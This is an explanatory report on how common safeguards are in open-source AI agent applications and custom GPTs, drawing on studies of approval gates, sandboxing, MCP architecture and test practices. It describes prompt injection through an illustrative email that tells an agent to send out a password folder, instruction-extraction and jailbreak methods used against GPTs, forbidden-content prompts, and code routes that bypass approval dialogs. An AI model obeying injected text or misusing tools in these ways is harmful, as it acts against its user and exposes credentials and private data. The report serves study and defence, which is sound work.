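# How common safety practices are in deployed open-source AI agent applications

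## Agent applications, their safety practices and what a survey can see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, reading a file or calling an online service. An agent application is the complete software around such a model, which feeds it instructions and data, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. Developers publish many of these applications openly, including coding assistants, research tools, browser controllers and personal assistants. An agent's failure can do more damage than an ordinary chatbot's bad answer. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) lists corrupted files, leaked private data, compromised credentials and financial loss as possible consequences.

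Developers can lower that risk by trying to keep hostile text from steering the model, limiting what the agent can reach, making the agent wait for a person's permission, and keeping a record of what it did. Estimates of how many developers use these practices depend heavily on what a researcher counts as a safety practice and how much of the software the researcher can see.

### From a model's output to an action

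In an assistant that can read its user's email and run commands on their computer, the language model only produces text. The application around it runs a loop that turns some of that text into action. It first gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. Here the list might hold two tools, `read_email` and `run_command`. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model writes a structured request to call `read_email` with today's date. The application recognises the format, fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes either another tool request or its final answer.

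In an agent application, the model selects which function runs and when while the program is running, whereas in a conventional program the developer's code fixes this. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) treats this difference as the reason agent applications need a kind of human oversight that ordinary software libraries do not.

Suppose one of the morning's messages contains an extra sentence that says to run a command copying the folder of saved passwords to an outside address before summarising. A stranger wrote it, but the model receives it in the same text as the user's request, and nothing in that text reliably distinguishes instructions from material to be read. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, it requests `run_command`, and the application runs the command just as it would one the user wanted. This is called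 prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Web pages, documents, bug reports and files in a code repository can carry such text as easily as email can. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer and only has to put the text where the agent will read it.

### What each practice would do

An injection defence is any measure meant to stop injected text from steering the agent, or to limit the harm if it does. Some defences work on the text. The assistant's developer could put markers around each message and instruct the model not to follow any orders between them, or have a second model screen incoming mail for commands. A reworded message may still get through. The definition also covers most of the measures below, since they limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds. A researcher who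 counts only text filters will therefore find far fewer defences than one who counts every measure that fits the definition.

Permission scoping limits which tools, files, commands, domains or credentials the agent can reach. The assistant might be allowed to read mail but not to send it or open the password folder. The injected command then fails even though the model tries to run it. Dai and colleagues give an example of scoping by website: Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser, has settings for allowed and prohibited domains. They treat the handling of secrets as a separate practice, which involves keeping passwords and access keys out of logs and out of any text that a tool returns to the model.

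Sandboxing runs the agent's actions in a container or restricted workspace, isolated from the rest of the machine. The injected command still runs, but the password folder is not in the container, and if the container has no network connection, the command cannot send anything out.

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. The user who asked for a summary would see a request to upload a folder of passwords and could refuse. Majeed and colleagues count a gate only if the code clearly shows a step that blocks the tool until the user answers. ChatMCP, an open-source chat program, passes this test because it opens a dialog that the user can close only by choosing to allow or cancel. The weak point of a gate is the person, who may start approving requests without reading them after seeing too many. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) refer to this habit as consent fatigue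 in *Agent Skills in the Wild*.

An allow list is a setting that determines in advance which servers or tools the agent may use without asking again. The application rejects the injected request if the user never enabled `run_command`, but runs the command without asking if the user did enable it, perhaps for a different job. An allow list therefore protects against tools the user does not need but does little to prevent misuse of the tools they do need. The two mechanisms can also overlap. The desktop assistant 5ire asks before a tool call whether to allow the tool always, never or only once, and answering "always" in effect replaces the gate with an allow list entry.

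Logging means recording the agent's connections, tool calls or errors so that someone can examine them later. It doesn't block harmful actions, but after the theft, a log of the command and its time would help the owner trace the message responsible and work out which passwords to change. NextChat, another open-source chat program, writes a log entry and then passes the model's request to the tool with no approval step. Majeed and colleagues count logging only if it is on by default, which excludes debugging output that developers turn on themselves. However, they accept a record of connections or errors as logging, so an application can meet their definition without keeping a full list of the commands it ran.

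### Hosts, clients and servers in the Model Context Protocol

Many agent applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool's developer can wrap it once, as an MCP server, and any application that follows the protocol can use it, so application developers don't have to write separate code for each outside tool.

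The protocol has three roles. The host is the AI application, which the user works with and which manages the model. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to a single server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. In the email example, the assistant is the host, and one server might give access to the mailbox and another to the command line. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and input formats of the server's tools. The host combines these lists and passes them to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, the server does the work, and the host adds the result to the model's text.

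Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the standard's official specification, has the host enforce security policy and consent and keep the full conversation. Servers receive only the information they need and cannot see into one another. Approval gates and allow lists therefore belong in the host, and a study of only server code will miss them however common they are.

A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, a transport called stdio. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives messages over the web through a transport called Streamable HTTP. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives as a local example a file-system server that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, launches on the user's computer, and as a remote example a server that the software-monitoring company Sentry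 runs on its own platform. A local server usually has a single client, while a remote one typically has many. Without a sandbox, a local server can generally do whatever the user's account can do. A remote server's operator has to decide which strangers may call it, under authentication rules that Model Context Protocol (2026) tightened again in the July 2026 version of the specification.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. The matching items for client applications are mostly recommendations. A human should always be able to deny a tool call, and clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them and log tool use for later audit. The specification thus recommends an approval mechanism but lets each developer decide whether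 to build one and what form it takes, so a developer can follow the binding rules without one. Majeed and colleagues describe the standard, less exactly, as specifying no approval mechanism at all.

In the July 2026 version, the maintainers deprecated the protocol feature called "logging", which lets a server send log messages to a client. The feature will still work for at least a year, but new software should not adopt it. The separate recommendation that clients log tool use is still in the specification, so the change could mislead anyone searching code for the word "logging".

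### Where developers publish agent software

Code repositories are the richest source of information. Anyone can read the source code, configuration files, documentation and tests of a public project on GitHub, the largest host for such projects.

OpenAI's GPT Store is nearly the opposite case. It lists custom GPTs, which are versions of the ChatGPT assistant that a creator has configured. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the creator supplies instructions and reference files, can enable built-in abilities such as web search and running code, and can connect either ready-made apps or "actions", which call outside services. A custom GPT with only instructions is a chatbot, but one with actions can fit the definition of an agent application. The store shows prospective users a name and a description, so researchers generally have to question the GPT itself to learn about its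 instructions. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, the company is moving all ChatGPT plans from custom GPTs to plugins, and the standard retirement date for business customers on its Enterprise plan is December 11, 2026.

MCP servers have an official registry, which describes each server and gives its web address or the location of its code, but does not store the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry accepts both open-source and closed-source servers if the public can install or reach them, but not servers on private networks. Its operators check that a publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name. They leave security scanning to the package registries that store the code and to the marketplaces that reuse the list.

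Skill marketplaces are newer. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. The agent first reads a short description, opens the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs any scripts it needs with its own permissions. Liu and colleagues studied two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, that gather skills from public repositories without mandatory security review. In the email assistant example, a skill gives an attacker a second way to commit the same theft. The attacker could put the sentence about the password folder in a skill for tidying an inbox, which the user installs on purpose and the model is expected to follow.

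### Four things a survey might count

An agent application is open source if anyone can read and reuse its code, and deployed if a copy is running for somebody. It can be one without the other. An open-source repository may have no users, or it may run on thousands of machines whose owners have each changed the settings. A company's hosted agent may serve many people while its code stays private. A survey that counts repositories gives an abandoned project the same weight as a popular one unless its designers correct for that. Popularity measures such as GitHub stars (bookmarks that users attach to a project) don't show how many copies are running.

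Even for a single application, the statement that it "has an approval gate" can mean four different things.

| Level | In the email assistant | How a researcher can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | The project's manual promises a question before every command | Reading the documentation |
| Present | The code contains a dialog that holds a command until the user answers | Static analysis |
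| Switched on | The copy on a particular user's computer runs in "ask first" mode | Inspecting that copy; live probing, for features visible over a network |
| Effective | The message about the passwords fails to get its command run | Attack tests |

Static analysis examines code or configuration without running it. It is practical for thousands of projects and can establish which settings a program starts with, but not what its users changed afterwards. It can also overstate a project's safeguards. Dai and colleagues describe applications that offer several ways to use the same capability, where a command that needs approval in the interactive window may be available to the model without it through an automatic mode or a web interface. Labelling approval as "present" for the whole application hides this difference. They therefore treat their counts as evidence that mechanisms are visible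 in a repository, not that they work. The counts may also miss hosted services and the settings of particular deployments.

Live probing means sending requests to a running service to see how it behaves. For example, a researcher can request a remote MCP server's list of tools without presenting credentials and see whether the server returns it. This gives direct evidence about a deployment, but only about what is visible from outside. A probe cannot reach a local server on somebody's laptop, a dialog inside a host application or a private log.

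In an attack test, the researcher feeds hostile text to a running application and watches for the harmful action. Only this method gives evidence of whether a safety practice works. One successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that this wording failed against this model with these settings. The model might have ignored the message even with no defence in place. To show that a particular practice stopped the attack, the researcher has to repeat the test with the practice removed. Researchers also often test a copy they installed themselves, which may not match the ones other people run.

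### Prevalence, precision and recall

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a given property, such as the share of MCP host applications with an approval gate. Nobody has a complete list of any of these populations, so each survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which it draws the items it examines. The survey cannot describe anything the frame omits. For example, a frame taken from the official MCP registry omits private servers. Liu and colleagues had to drop skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they warn that malicious skills are probably over-represented among those, which would make the remaining skills look safer than the full set once available.

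Surveys of thousands of projects also need an automatic detector, which may be a set of search rules or a language model that reads the code. The detector's precision is the share of its positive findings that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applications have an approval gate, and a detector flags 250 applications, 200 of them correctly. Its precision is 80% and its recall is about 67%, and the survey reports a prevalence of 25% when the true figure is 30%. A looser detector run on the same applications might flag 400, 280 of them correctly. Its precision is then 70%, its recall is about 93% and the reported prevalence is 40%.

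To measure these figures, people have to label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the detector's. Checking only the items the detector flagged gives its precision. Measuring recall also requires checking items it didn't flag, which is slow when the property is rare. A researcher with good estimates of a detector's errors can correct the reported rate, but without them can't even tell whether it is too high or too low. Missed approval gates make the software look less safe than it is, while missed vulnerabilities make it look safer.

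## Custom GPTs tested with extraction and injection prompts

Researchers have tested thousands of custom GPTs in OpenAI's store by attacking them and treating a successful attack as a sign that a defence is missing. This method suits any application whose code cannot be inspected. The results are a useful comparison, but they cannot show how common safeguards are in open-source agents, because custom GPTs are hosted, closed applications.

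Every custom GPT has an instruction text, and some also have reference files, tools or connections to outside services. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei and Xue, 2025) explains that the platform joins the instructions to each user message and passes both to the model. The instructions open with a standard sentence that describes the GPT as a customised version of ChatGPT. If that sentence appears in a reply, the GPT has probably started to recite its instructions, so testers can use it as a simple check of whether an extraction prompt worked.

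Most of the tests ask the GPT to reveal those instructions. The tester acts as the user, and a successful attack harms the GPT's creator, whose work a competitor could copy. In the email assistant example, by contrast, a stranger's text makes the agent act against its own user.

### How many GPTs revealed their instructions

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and the first tests followed within weeks. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by others, with up to three attempts at each. They obtained the instructions of 210 of the 216, and the uploaded files of all 24 GPTs whose files they tried to extract.

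*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,000 GPTs and recorded 920 cases of prompt leakage, in which the GPT revealed its instructions, and 946 cases of "target hijacking", in which a tester's command replaced the GPT's normal task. In the paper's example, the command makes a GPT answer every request with the same short phrase. The researchers also got 773 GPTs to produce content that OpenAI's rules forbid, and 412 to leak knowledge files. These rates do not describe the store as a whole, because the researchers gave priority to GPTs that could analyse data, run code and handle files, features they associated with the risks under study.

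Wei and Xue tested a larger sample between July and October 2024: 10,000 GPTs drawn at random from a list of 100,000 and spread across three levels of use. They allowed up to ten tries in each phase of the attack. Simple requests for the instructions worked on 9,515 GPTs. Requests disguised as another job, such as translation or spell-checking, worked on 161 more, and versions refined by hand worked on another 217. For the remaining 107, they asked each GPT about its purpose over several turns and had it help write instructions for a similar chatbot. They judged 54 of these reconstructions good enough because a copy that used them gave answers similar to the original's.

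A model can invent plausible instructions, so a reply that looks like a leak might not be one. To check for this, Wei and Xue extracted the instructions of 500 GPTs three times, and for about 80% of the GPTs the versions were more than 90% alike on most of the similarity measures. They also built copies of GPTs from 50 of the texts they had extracted by hand. The copies' answers were almost as similar to the originals' answers as two answers from the same original were to each other. This is good evidence that most of the leaked texts were genuine.

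*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) took a random sample of about 5% of Beetrove, a public dataset of 349,000 GPTs. Of the sampled GPTs, 14,904 were still accessible. The paper gives that number as the size of its study, but its counts by category add up to only about 4,650 tested GPTs. This is because it tested just 200 GPTs from the store's "Other" category and 200 with no category, although those two groups make up most of the sample. A single prompt per GPT produced leaks in 92.9% of the tests, and the rate was about the same in both of those groups.

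*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, December 2025) tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store, about 96 in total, running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 models. A basic request revealed the instructions of 80.2%. The researchers then tried a dozen stronger methods on the remaining 19 or so. Three well-known jailbreaks failed every time, but a long series of invented examples of compliance worked on 84% of these remaining GPTs.

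| Study | GPTs tested | How the researchers chose them | Share that revealed their instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 216 | 16 by OpenAI, 200 from an online directory | 97% |
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 | For risky features and ample usage data | 92% |
| Wei and Xue | 10,000 | At random across three levels of use | 95% to simple requests, 99% including disguised ones |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,650 | Mostly at random from a public dataset | 93% |
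| Wu and colleagues | About 96 | Top-ranked in the store | 80% to a basic request |

The lower figure for 2025 does not show that creators had become more careful, because the samples, prompts and numbers of tries differ and OpenAI had changed the underlying models.

### Whether defensive instructions helped

Some creators add a passage that tells the model to keep its instructions secret. Wei and Xue used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to find such passages, which appeared in 2,157 GPTs, about 22% of their sample. Of these, 77.5% still revealed their instructions in response to the simple requests.

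That result shows a weakness in the method, because a high success rate can come from absent defences, poor ones or both. About 1,670 GPTs had a defensive passage and leaked anyway. Treating every leak as a missing defence would put the undefended share of the sample at 95%, when about 78% had no defensive passage.

The defensive passages seem to have made some difference. Wei and Xue's figures imply that every GPT without one revealed its instructions in response to the simple requests, while 22.5% of those with one resisted. However, their count of defended GPTs appears to include all that resisted, even the 53 whose instructions they never obtained in any form. For those 53, they could only have inferred the passage from the resistance it was supposed to explain. Some GPTs also left out the defensive passage when they revealed the rest of their text, so some counted as undefended may have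 had one. Both errors would make the passages look more effective than they were.

The wording mattered too. The weakest passages only forbade disclosure, while stronger ones were longer, gave examples of hostile requests and prescribed a fixed refusal. Even so, some GPTs complied with a request that their own instructions listed as forbidden. Wei and Xue suggest checking messages with a rule-based filter before they reach the model, since the model does not follow its instructions reliably.

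Two of the other studies tested defensive text directly. Yu and colleagues put a popular defensive passage into test GPTs, and four of them, all experienced in such attacks, each had ten tries at every version. At least one of the four got past the passage in each version. All four extracted the instructions from the GPT that could run code, but only one succeeded against the GPT that could not, and needed nine tries.

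Wu and colleagues had better results. They rebuilt some of the top GPTs from the leaked material (their percentages imply 27 copies), added defensive passages and repeated the attacks. The strongest attack on the instructions worked on 96.3% of the copies without the passages and on none with them. Comparing the same GPTs with and without the passages gives much better evidence than comparing different creators' GPTs. But Wu and colleagues knew the attacks when they wrote the passages, and even listed some of them in the text. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they did not let an attacker adapt to the defense. They also left open how often the passages would make a GPT refuse legitimate requests. The two experiments suggest that a well-written passage can stop known attacks but may not stop a persistent attacker.

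Ogundoyin and colleagues do not report how many of their GPTs had defensive instructions. They attribute the few GPTs' strong resistance to safeguards that the creators added. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes partly from asking the GPTs which model they ran on.

### Forbidden content and the underlying model

All custom GPTs run on OpenAI's models, so testing thousands of them is partly testing the same few models over and over. Ogundoyin and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters. Besides the leakage prompt, they sent each GPT six prompts asking for content it should refuse to produce, and recorded whether it complied. They then sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's standard models.

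| What the prompt asked for | Custom GPTs that complied | Standard models that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, framed as role play | 96.5% | 4 of 8 |
| A fake email from a bank | 91.2% | 0 of 8 |
| A message luring someone to a false login page | 80.1% | 0 of 8 |
| Malicious code, framed as part of a play | 69.5% | 2 of 8 |
| Piracy websites, supposedly in order to avoid them | 51.4% | 4 of 8 |
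| A persona free of the usual rules | 6.0% | 1 of 8 |

The platform probably explains much of the role-play result. Standard GPT-4 also failed that test, and the custom GPTs that answered when asked about their model named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The fake-email result suggests that customisation matters too, since most custom GPTs wrote one and no standard model did. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customisation can weaken a model's protections. The persona prompt complicates that conclusion, because 94% of the custom GPTs rejected a persona that GPT-4 accepted. The comparison cannot precisely separate the creators' contribution from OpenAI's, because each standard model has only one yes-or-no result per test and the custom GPTs' underlying models are known only from their own answers.

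The results varied partly with the GPTs' purpose. Programming GPTs wrote the malicious code in 88% of tests, compared with 39% for image-making GPTs. Productivity GPTs wrote the message about the false login page in 94% of tests, compared with 55% for programming GPTs. A tool for writing code is naturally more likely to write malicious code, so these differences don't necessarily reflect the creators' attention to safety.

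A GPT's popularity was a poor predictor of its vulnerability. The researchers scored each GPT's popularity using its conversations, ratings and reviews, then divided each category into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. They report that the less popular GPTs were more vulnerable, but the ranges of attack success rates hardly differ. Depending on the attack and category, the rates ran from 0.6% to 99.3% in the top group and from 1.9% to 98.2% in the bottom group.

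The study's main finding is that more than 95% of GPTs lack adequate protection, but it does not define "adequate". Its detailed counts are easier to interpret, though they leave out the "Other" and uncategorised GPTs. Only 0.5% of the GPTs counted resisted all seven prompts, while 31.4% failed exactly six and 2.5% failed all seven. The introduction mistakenly describes the 31.4% as failing all seven.

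None of these prompts made a GPT act on a file, an account or another system. They tested what the GPT would write when a user asked, which is relevant to chatbot misuse, but they did not test whether an agent can be made to act against its user.

### Tools, files and outside services

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing actions. Nine of their roughly 96 GPTs had neither tools nor files, about half had only OpenAI's built-in tools, and about a third were connected to outside services. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the GPT used the right tool to carry out a prohibited operation in at least one of three attempts. The prohibited operations were creating a violent image, listing the top-level folders of the machine that runs the GPT's code, and finding and summarising an erotic story.

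Direct requests succeeded in 33% of tests with the image tool, 38% with the code tool and 48% with the web browser. The leakage rate for the same collection of GPTs was 80%, so a GPT that reveals its instructions will not necessarily misuse its tools. Most GPTs in Wei and Xue's sample had no passage asking for secrecy, so some of their creators may not have considered leakage a failure.

Wu and colleagues then placed the same requests outside the chat, either in another program that ChatGPT's desktop application could read or in an uploaded document. Average success rose to 92% for the program and 95% for the document. Unlike the email assistant's user, the tester explicitly told the GPT to follow the commands in the program or document. The results therefore show that OpenAI's checks were weaker for text from outside the chat than for text the user typed, but not how often a GPT would obey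 such text if the user had asked only for a summary. The defensive passages described above reduced tool misuse on the rebuilt copies by an average of 83 percentage points, leaving attack success rates between 0% and 19%.

Su and colleagues found that the GPTs that kept their files safe had a setting that stopped users from running code through prompts. They also found that GPTs a user opened in the same period shared a workspace, so a single insecure GPT could expose the files of the others. Creators could not fix this flaw by writing better instructions.

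Wei and Xue examined 10,000 GPTs and found that 1,568 connected to outside services. Of these, 738 passed on conversational information such as the user's question. This is not necessarily abuse, since a search service needs the question to work. The researchers also used Llama 3 to look for GPTs that collected personal data their function did not require. It flagged 18 of 1,293 GPTs, and the researchers confirmed eight by triggering the services themselves. Most of the eight collected email addresses unnecessarily. ChatGPT asks for the user's consent before it contacts an outside service, which is a form of approval gate, but according to Wei and Xue, users usually don't know why the GPT is making the call or which data it will share.

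### The store in late 2026

ChatGPT no longer offers most of the models behind these results. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until April 3. The same GPT may now resist an attack that worked in 2025, or be vulnerable to one that failed, even if its creator has changed nothing. Wu and colleagues suspect that the well-known jailbreaks failed in their tests because OpenAI had trained its models on them.

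OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to an August help page quoted in a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* states that existing GPTs keep working until their retirement date, which may differ between accounts. In *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, Blanco (2026) wrote on December 2 that links to custom GPTs would stop working on December 11. Once the original GPTs are retired, researchers will not be able to repeat these tests on them.

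The plugins that replace custom GPTs combine reusable instructions with connected apps. The software vendor Pickaxe reports that the migration will turn a GPT's instructions into a skill inside the plugin, but creators will have to rebuild custom actions separately. Any defensive passages in the instructions would therefore move into software that none of these studies tested.

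## A review of safeguards and tests in 157 popular agent projects

Dai and colleagues looked for safeguards directly in the code of 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub, instead of inferring them from attacks. They found some form of approval, authorization or sandboxing in most projects, but very few tests of whether hostile text could steer the agent.

### Choosing the projects and labelling their code

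The researchers searched GitHub for general phrases such as "AI agent" and "autonomous agent", and for narrower ones about coding, browser control, computer use and MCP. They also added projects from curated lists and used the projects they found to look for related ones. A project needed at least 100 stars in May 2026. It also had to connect to a language model, contain either a runnable program or the file that describes how to install one, and give the model at least one way to act, such as running commands, editing files, controlling a browser or calling tools through MCP.

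When the researchers repeated the searches on May 21, 2026, the hits added up to 5,852. That total counts a project once for each phrase it matched and includes many hits that would have failed the criteria, so it is not the number of agents on GitHub. The paper does not report how many distinct projects were considered or how many failed each criterion, so readers cannot tell what share of popular agents the 157 make up. Dai and colleagues describe the 157 as a fixed sample rather than a census.

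Coding projects make up 46% of the sample, with 42 agents that automate software engineering and 30 coding assistants. The rest are 31 personal assistants, 21 research agents, 19 agents that operate a browser or computer, and 14 agents built for a particular field.

Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings, tests and deployment files, and recorded findings in four layers:

- execution surfaces, the places where the agent can receive requests or affect something outside itself;
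- safeguards, which authorize, limit, monitor or block its actions;
- testing artifacts, which include ordinary tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks;
- risk scenarios, in which the agent's behaviour could reach a sensitive action, a secret or stored data.

Every label had to point to something in the repository, and one file could have several. A plugin might count as an execution surface because it adds tools, as a safeguard because it checks permissions, and as part of a risk scenario because it lets untrusted text reach those tools. The risk scenarios deserve a closer look, but the researchers did not confirm them as vulnerabilities.

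### Safeguards and their denominators

Dai and colleagues report each safeguard as a share of the projects that have the matching capability, which is fairer than including projects that have nothing to guard. The denominators are still nearly the whole sample, because almost every project can run commands, access files and handle credentials.

| Capability | Projects with it | Approval or authorization | Sandboxing | Permission policies | Secret management or redaction |
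|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 148 | 92.6% | 69.6% | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| File access | 153 | not given | 69.9% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Handling credentials | 155 | 91.6% | 69.0% | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| Plugins and MCP | 144 | 93.8% | not given | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Browser sessions | 119 | 92.4% | not given | 72.3% | 67.2% |

Of the projects with plugins or MCP, 72.9% have an explicit list or configuration of the added tools. Of the projects with browser sessions, 73.1% restrict which websites or session data the agent can use.

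The approval column is the easiest to misread because it covers any explicit grant that a program requires before a powerful action or before access to sensitive parts of its interface. This includes both the confirmation prompts in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and the access token that Cherry Studio, a desktop AI application, requires from other programs that call it. The token blocks unauthorized programs, but it does not make the agent wait for a person before acting. The 92.6% therefore doesn't measure how common approval gates are. Majeed and colleagues used a much narrower definition and found gates in only 37.2% of applications that use MCP.

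The figures in the other columns barely change from row to row, with sandboxing between 69% and 70% and secret management between 63% and 68%. This would be expected if the researchers gave each project a single label per safeguard, then counted how often it coincided with each capability. If so, 103 of the projects that can run commands (69.6%) also have a sandbox somewhere, but the commands may not run inside it. The paper does not make clear whether the labels were assigned this way, so it is safest to read every percentage in the table as an upper limit on the share of projects that guard that particular capability, setting aside any safeguards the reviewers missed.

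Of the 155 projects that handle credentials, 56 had no visible method of keeping them out of logs, tool outputs and the model's text. One was agent-browser, a browser-control program from the web company Vercel. The reviewers found that its browser and command-line paths could reach secrets in the program's environment, browser data and cloud profiles. In the email assistant example, an attacker who could make a tool print the mailbox's access key would not need the password folder. Gemini CLI, by contrast, redacts its logs and removes sensitive values from the environment before tools run.

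### One guarded route to the shell and one open one

Suppose the email assistant's developer adds a dialog to the chat window that shows each `run_command` request and waits for the user's approval. Months later, the developer adds a scheduler so that the assistant can summarise mail overnight. The scheduler has no window, so its code passes the model's requests straight to the function that runs commands. A hostile message processed overnight can then cause a theft that the user could have stopped in the chat window. A reviewer who finds the dialog will still correctly record that the project has approval, and the project will count towards the 92.6%.

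Dai and colleagues recorded this kind of path in 123 of the 157 projects, where an action that one mode checks may be reachable through another. Of these, 114 had an approval or authorization control somewhere. The 123 include suspected gaps as well as real ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is included because it has several modes for running shell commands and its permissions depend on the approval and sandbox settings. The researchers ask whether these limits still apply when the mode changes, but do not report that they fail.

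The reviewers describe a clearer case in hexstrike-ai, which connects models to security-testing tools. It has an interface that lets programs run commands on the host machine without authenticating, and the reviewers found no sandbox. A chat application that uses hexstrike-ai through MCP may well ask its user before each tool call, but a request sent directly to the interface bypasses that application, so the user isn't asked.

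Dai and colleagues propose attaching controls to the action instead of the interface. In the example, the check would sit inside the function that runs commands, so it would also apply to the scheduler, which would have to refuse when nobody was there to answer. They also recommend a test for each powerful route that fails if someone removes the control. Such a test would have caught the scheduler as soon as the developer added it.

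### Tests for ordinary bugs and tests for attacks

Tests are the part of the study where popular projects look most uneven. Of the 157:

- 137 (87.3%) have conventional software tests;
- 95 (60.5%) have tests related to security or safety;
- 78 (49.7%) have evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks of some kind;
- 8 (5.1%) have tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

The security tests can be quite thorough. Browser Use, the browser-control program described earlier, has tests checking that it blocks prohibited domains, that text placed in a web address cannot bypass the domain check, and that password fields are removed before a page reaches the model. None of these tests requires a hostile message, but they check defences that would limit the harm from an injection, since a hijacked agent that cannot visit the attacker's site will find it harder to send anything there.

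The eight projects with attack tests also vary in what they test. oh-my-claudecode, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has tests that check that a fixed header comes first in its helper agents' prompts, that text from the system, files and the user stays in order, and that the program rejects malformed file paths. These checks are useful, but they do not show whether a model would obey a hostile sentence inside one of the files. Hermes Agent, a general-purpose assistant, has injection tests for its scheduled tools and bundled skills.

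Tests for injection and similar attacks seem most necessary where untrusted content, such as a web page, a file or a tool's reply, has a path to influence a later command, file operation or disclosure of data. The researchers recorded such a path in 45 of the 157 projects, and only one of the 45 had a test for these attacks.

The count of 45 looks too low. An agent that reads files and runs commands generally has such a path once someone else writes one of the files, and nearly all of the 157 projects can do both. The reviewers may have recorded the path only where it was conspicuous. Another sign of an undercount is that seven of the eight projects with attack tests fall outside the 45, so their developers tested for a danger that the reviewers had not recorded. Even if all 157 projects had such a path, the conclusion would hardly change, since 149 of them (94.9%) would lack the tests.

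Projects without an attack test can still have defences. Among the 45 projects, 39 had approval or authorization controls, 27 had permission policies, 25 managed or redacted secrets and 24 restricted browsing. Browser Use tests its domain controls, but it is one of the 44 projects without an attack test, which would check whether all the safeguards together work against hostile text.

Developers could write that check in two ways. The cheaper way is to replace the model with a script that always requests the forbidden command, then confirm that the application refuses it or asks the user. The result is the same every time and shows whether the controls around the model work even if the injection succeeds. The more expensive way is to give a real model the hostile message many times and count how often it follows the injected instructions. Those results vary between runs and can change whenever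 the provider updates the model, so they fit badly into test suites that expect a clear pass or fail.

### What developers test instead

Hasan, Li and colleagues examined the tests themselves in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), which *Empirical Software Engineering* published in 2026. They collected 39 frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, and 439 applications built with such frameworks. These projects contained almost 127,000 distinct test functions. The researchers classified 377 from frameworks and 382 from applications by hand.

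Most of the testing focused on the predictable parts of the software. About 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests covered tools, parsers, databases and similar resources. In both groups, about 5% of tests covered the model itself and about 1% covered prompts. Adversarial fuzzing, which feeds a program many hostile or malformed inputs, was rare.

The study doesn't show how often developers test guardrails, because it groups them with rate limits, timeouts and access controls. That category was among the four most tested in both groups, which fits the finding by Dai and colleagues that security tests are fairly common while attack tests are not. The two samples also weight projects differently. Dai and colleagues count each project once, whereas Hasan and colleagues drew tests in proportion to the number in each repository, so their percentages describe the typical test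 rather than the typical application. Ten repositories held about 70% of the application tests.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers neglect to test models and prompts because they prefer to test things they can control and observe, and a model's answers vary. A second model can grade the output, but this costs money, slows the tests and adds the grader's own biases. Only 1.1% of the application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, a library for this kind of grading. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the coding agent Qwen Code CLI had no automated test of how well it did its job, so some releases passed all the public functional tests even though they made the agent less effective or less efficient.

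Dai and colleagues' figure of 87.3% would probably be a good deal lower in a sample that included obscure applications. Before checking for tests, Hasan and colleagues had 1,144 applications that were at least a month old, had several contributors and were under regular development. Only 439 of these (38%) had two or more test files with the standard Python name. That understates the rate of testing, because some of the others surely had a single test file or used other names. Among popular frameworks with at least 1,000 stars, 41 of 46 (89%) had at least one such file, which is close to Dai and colleagues' figure.

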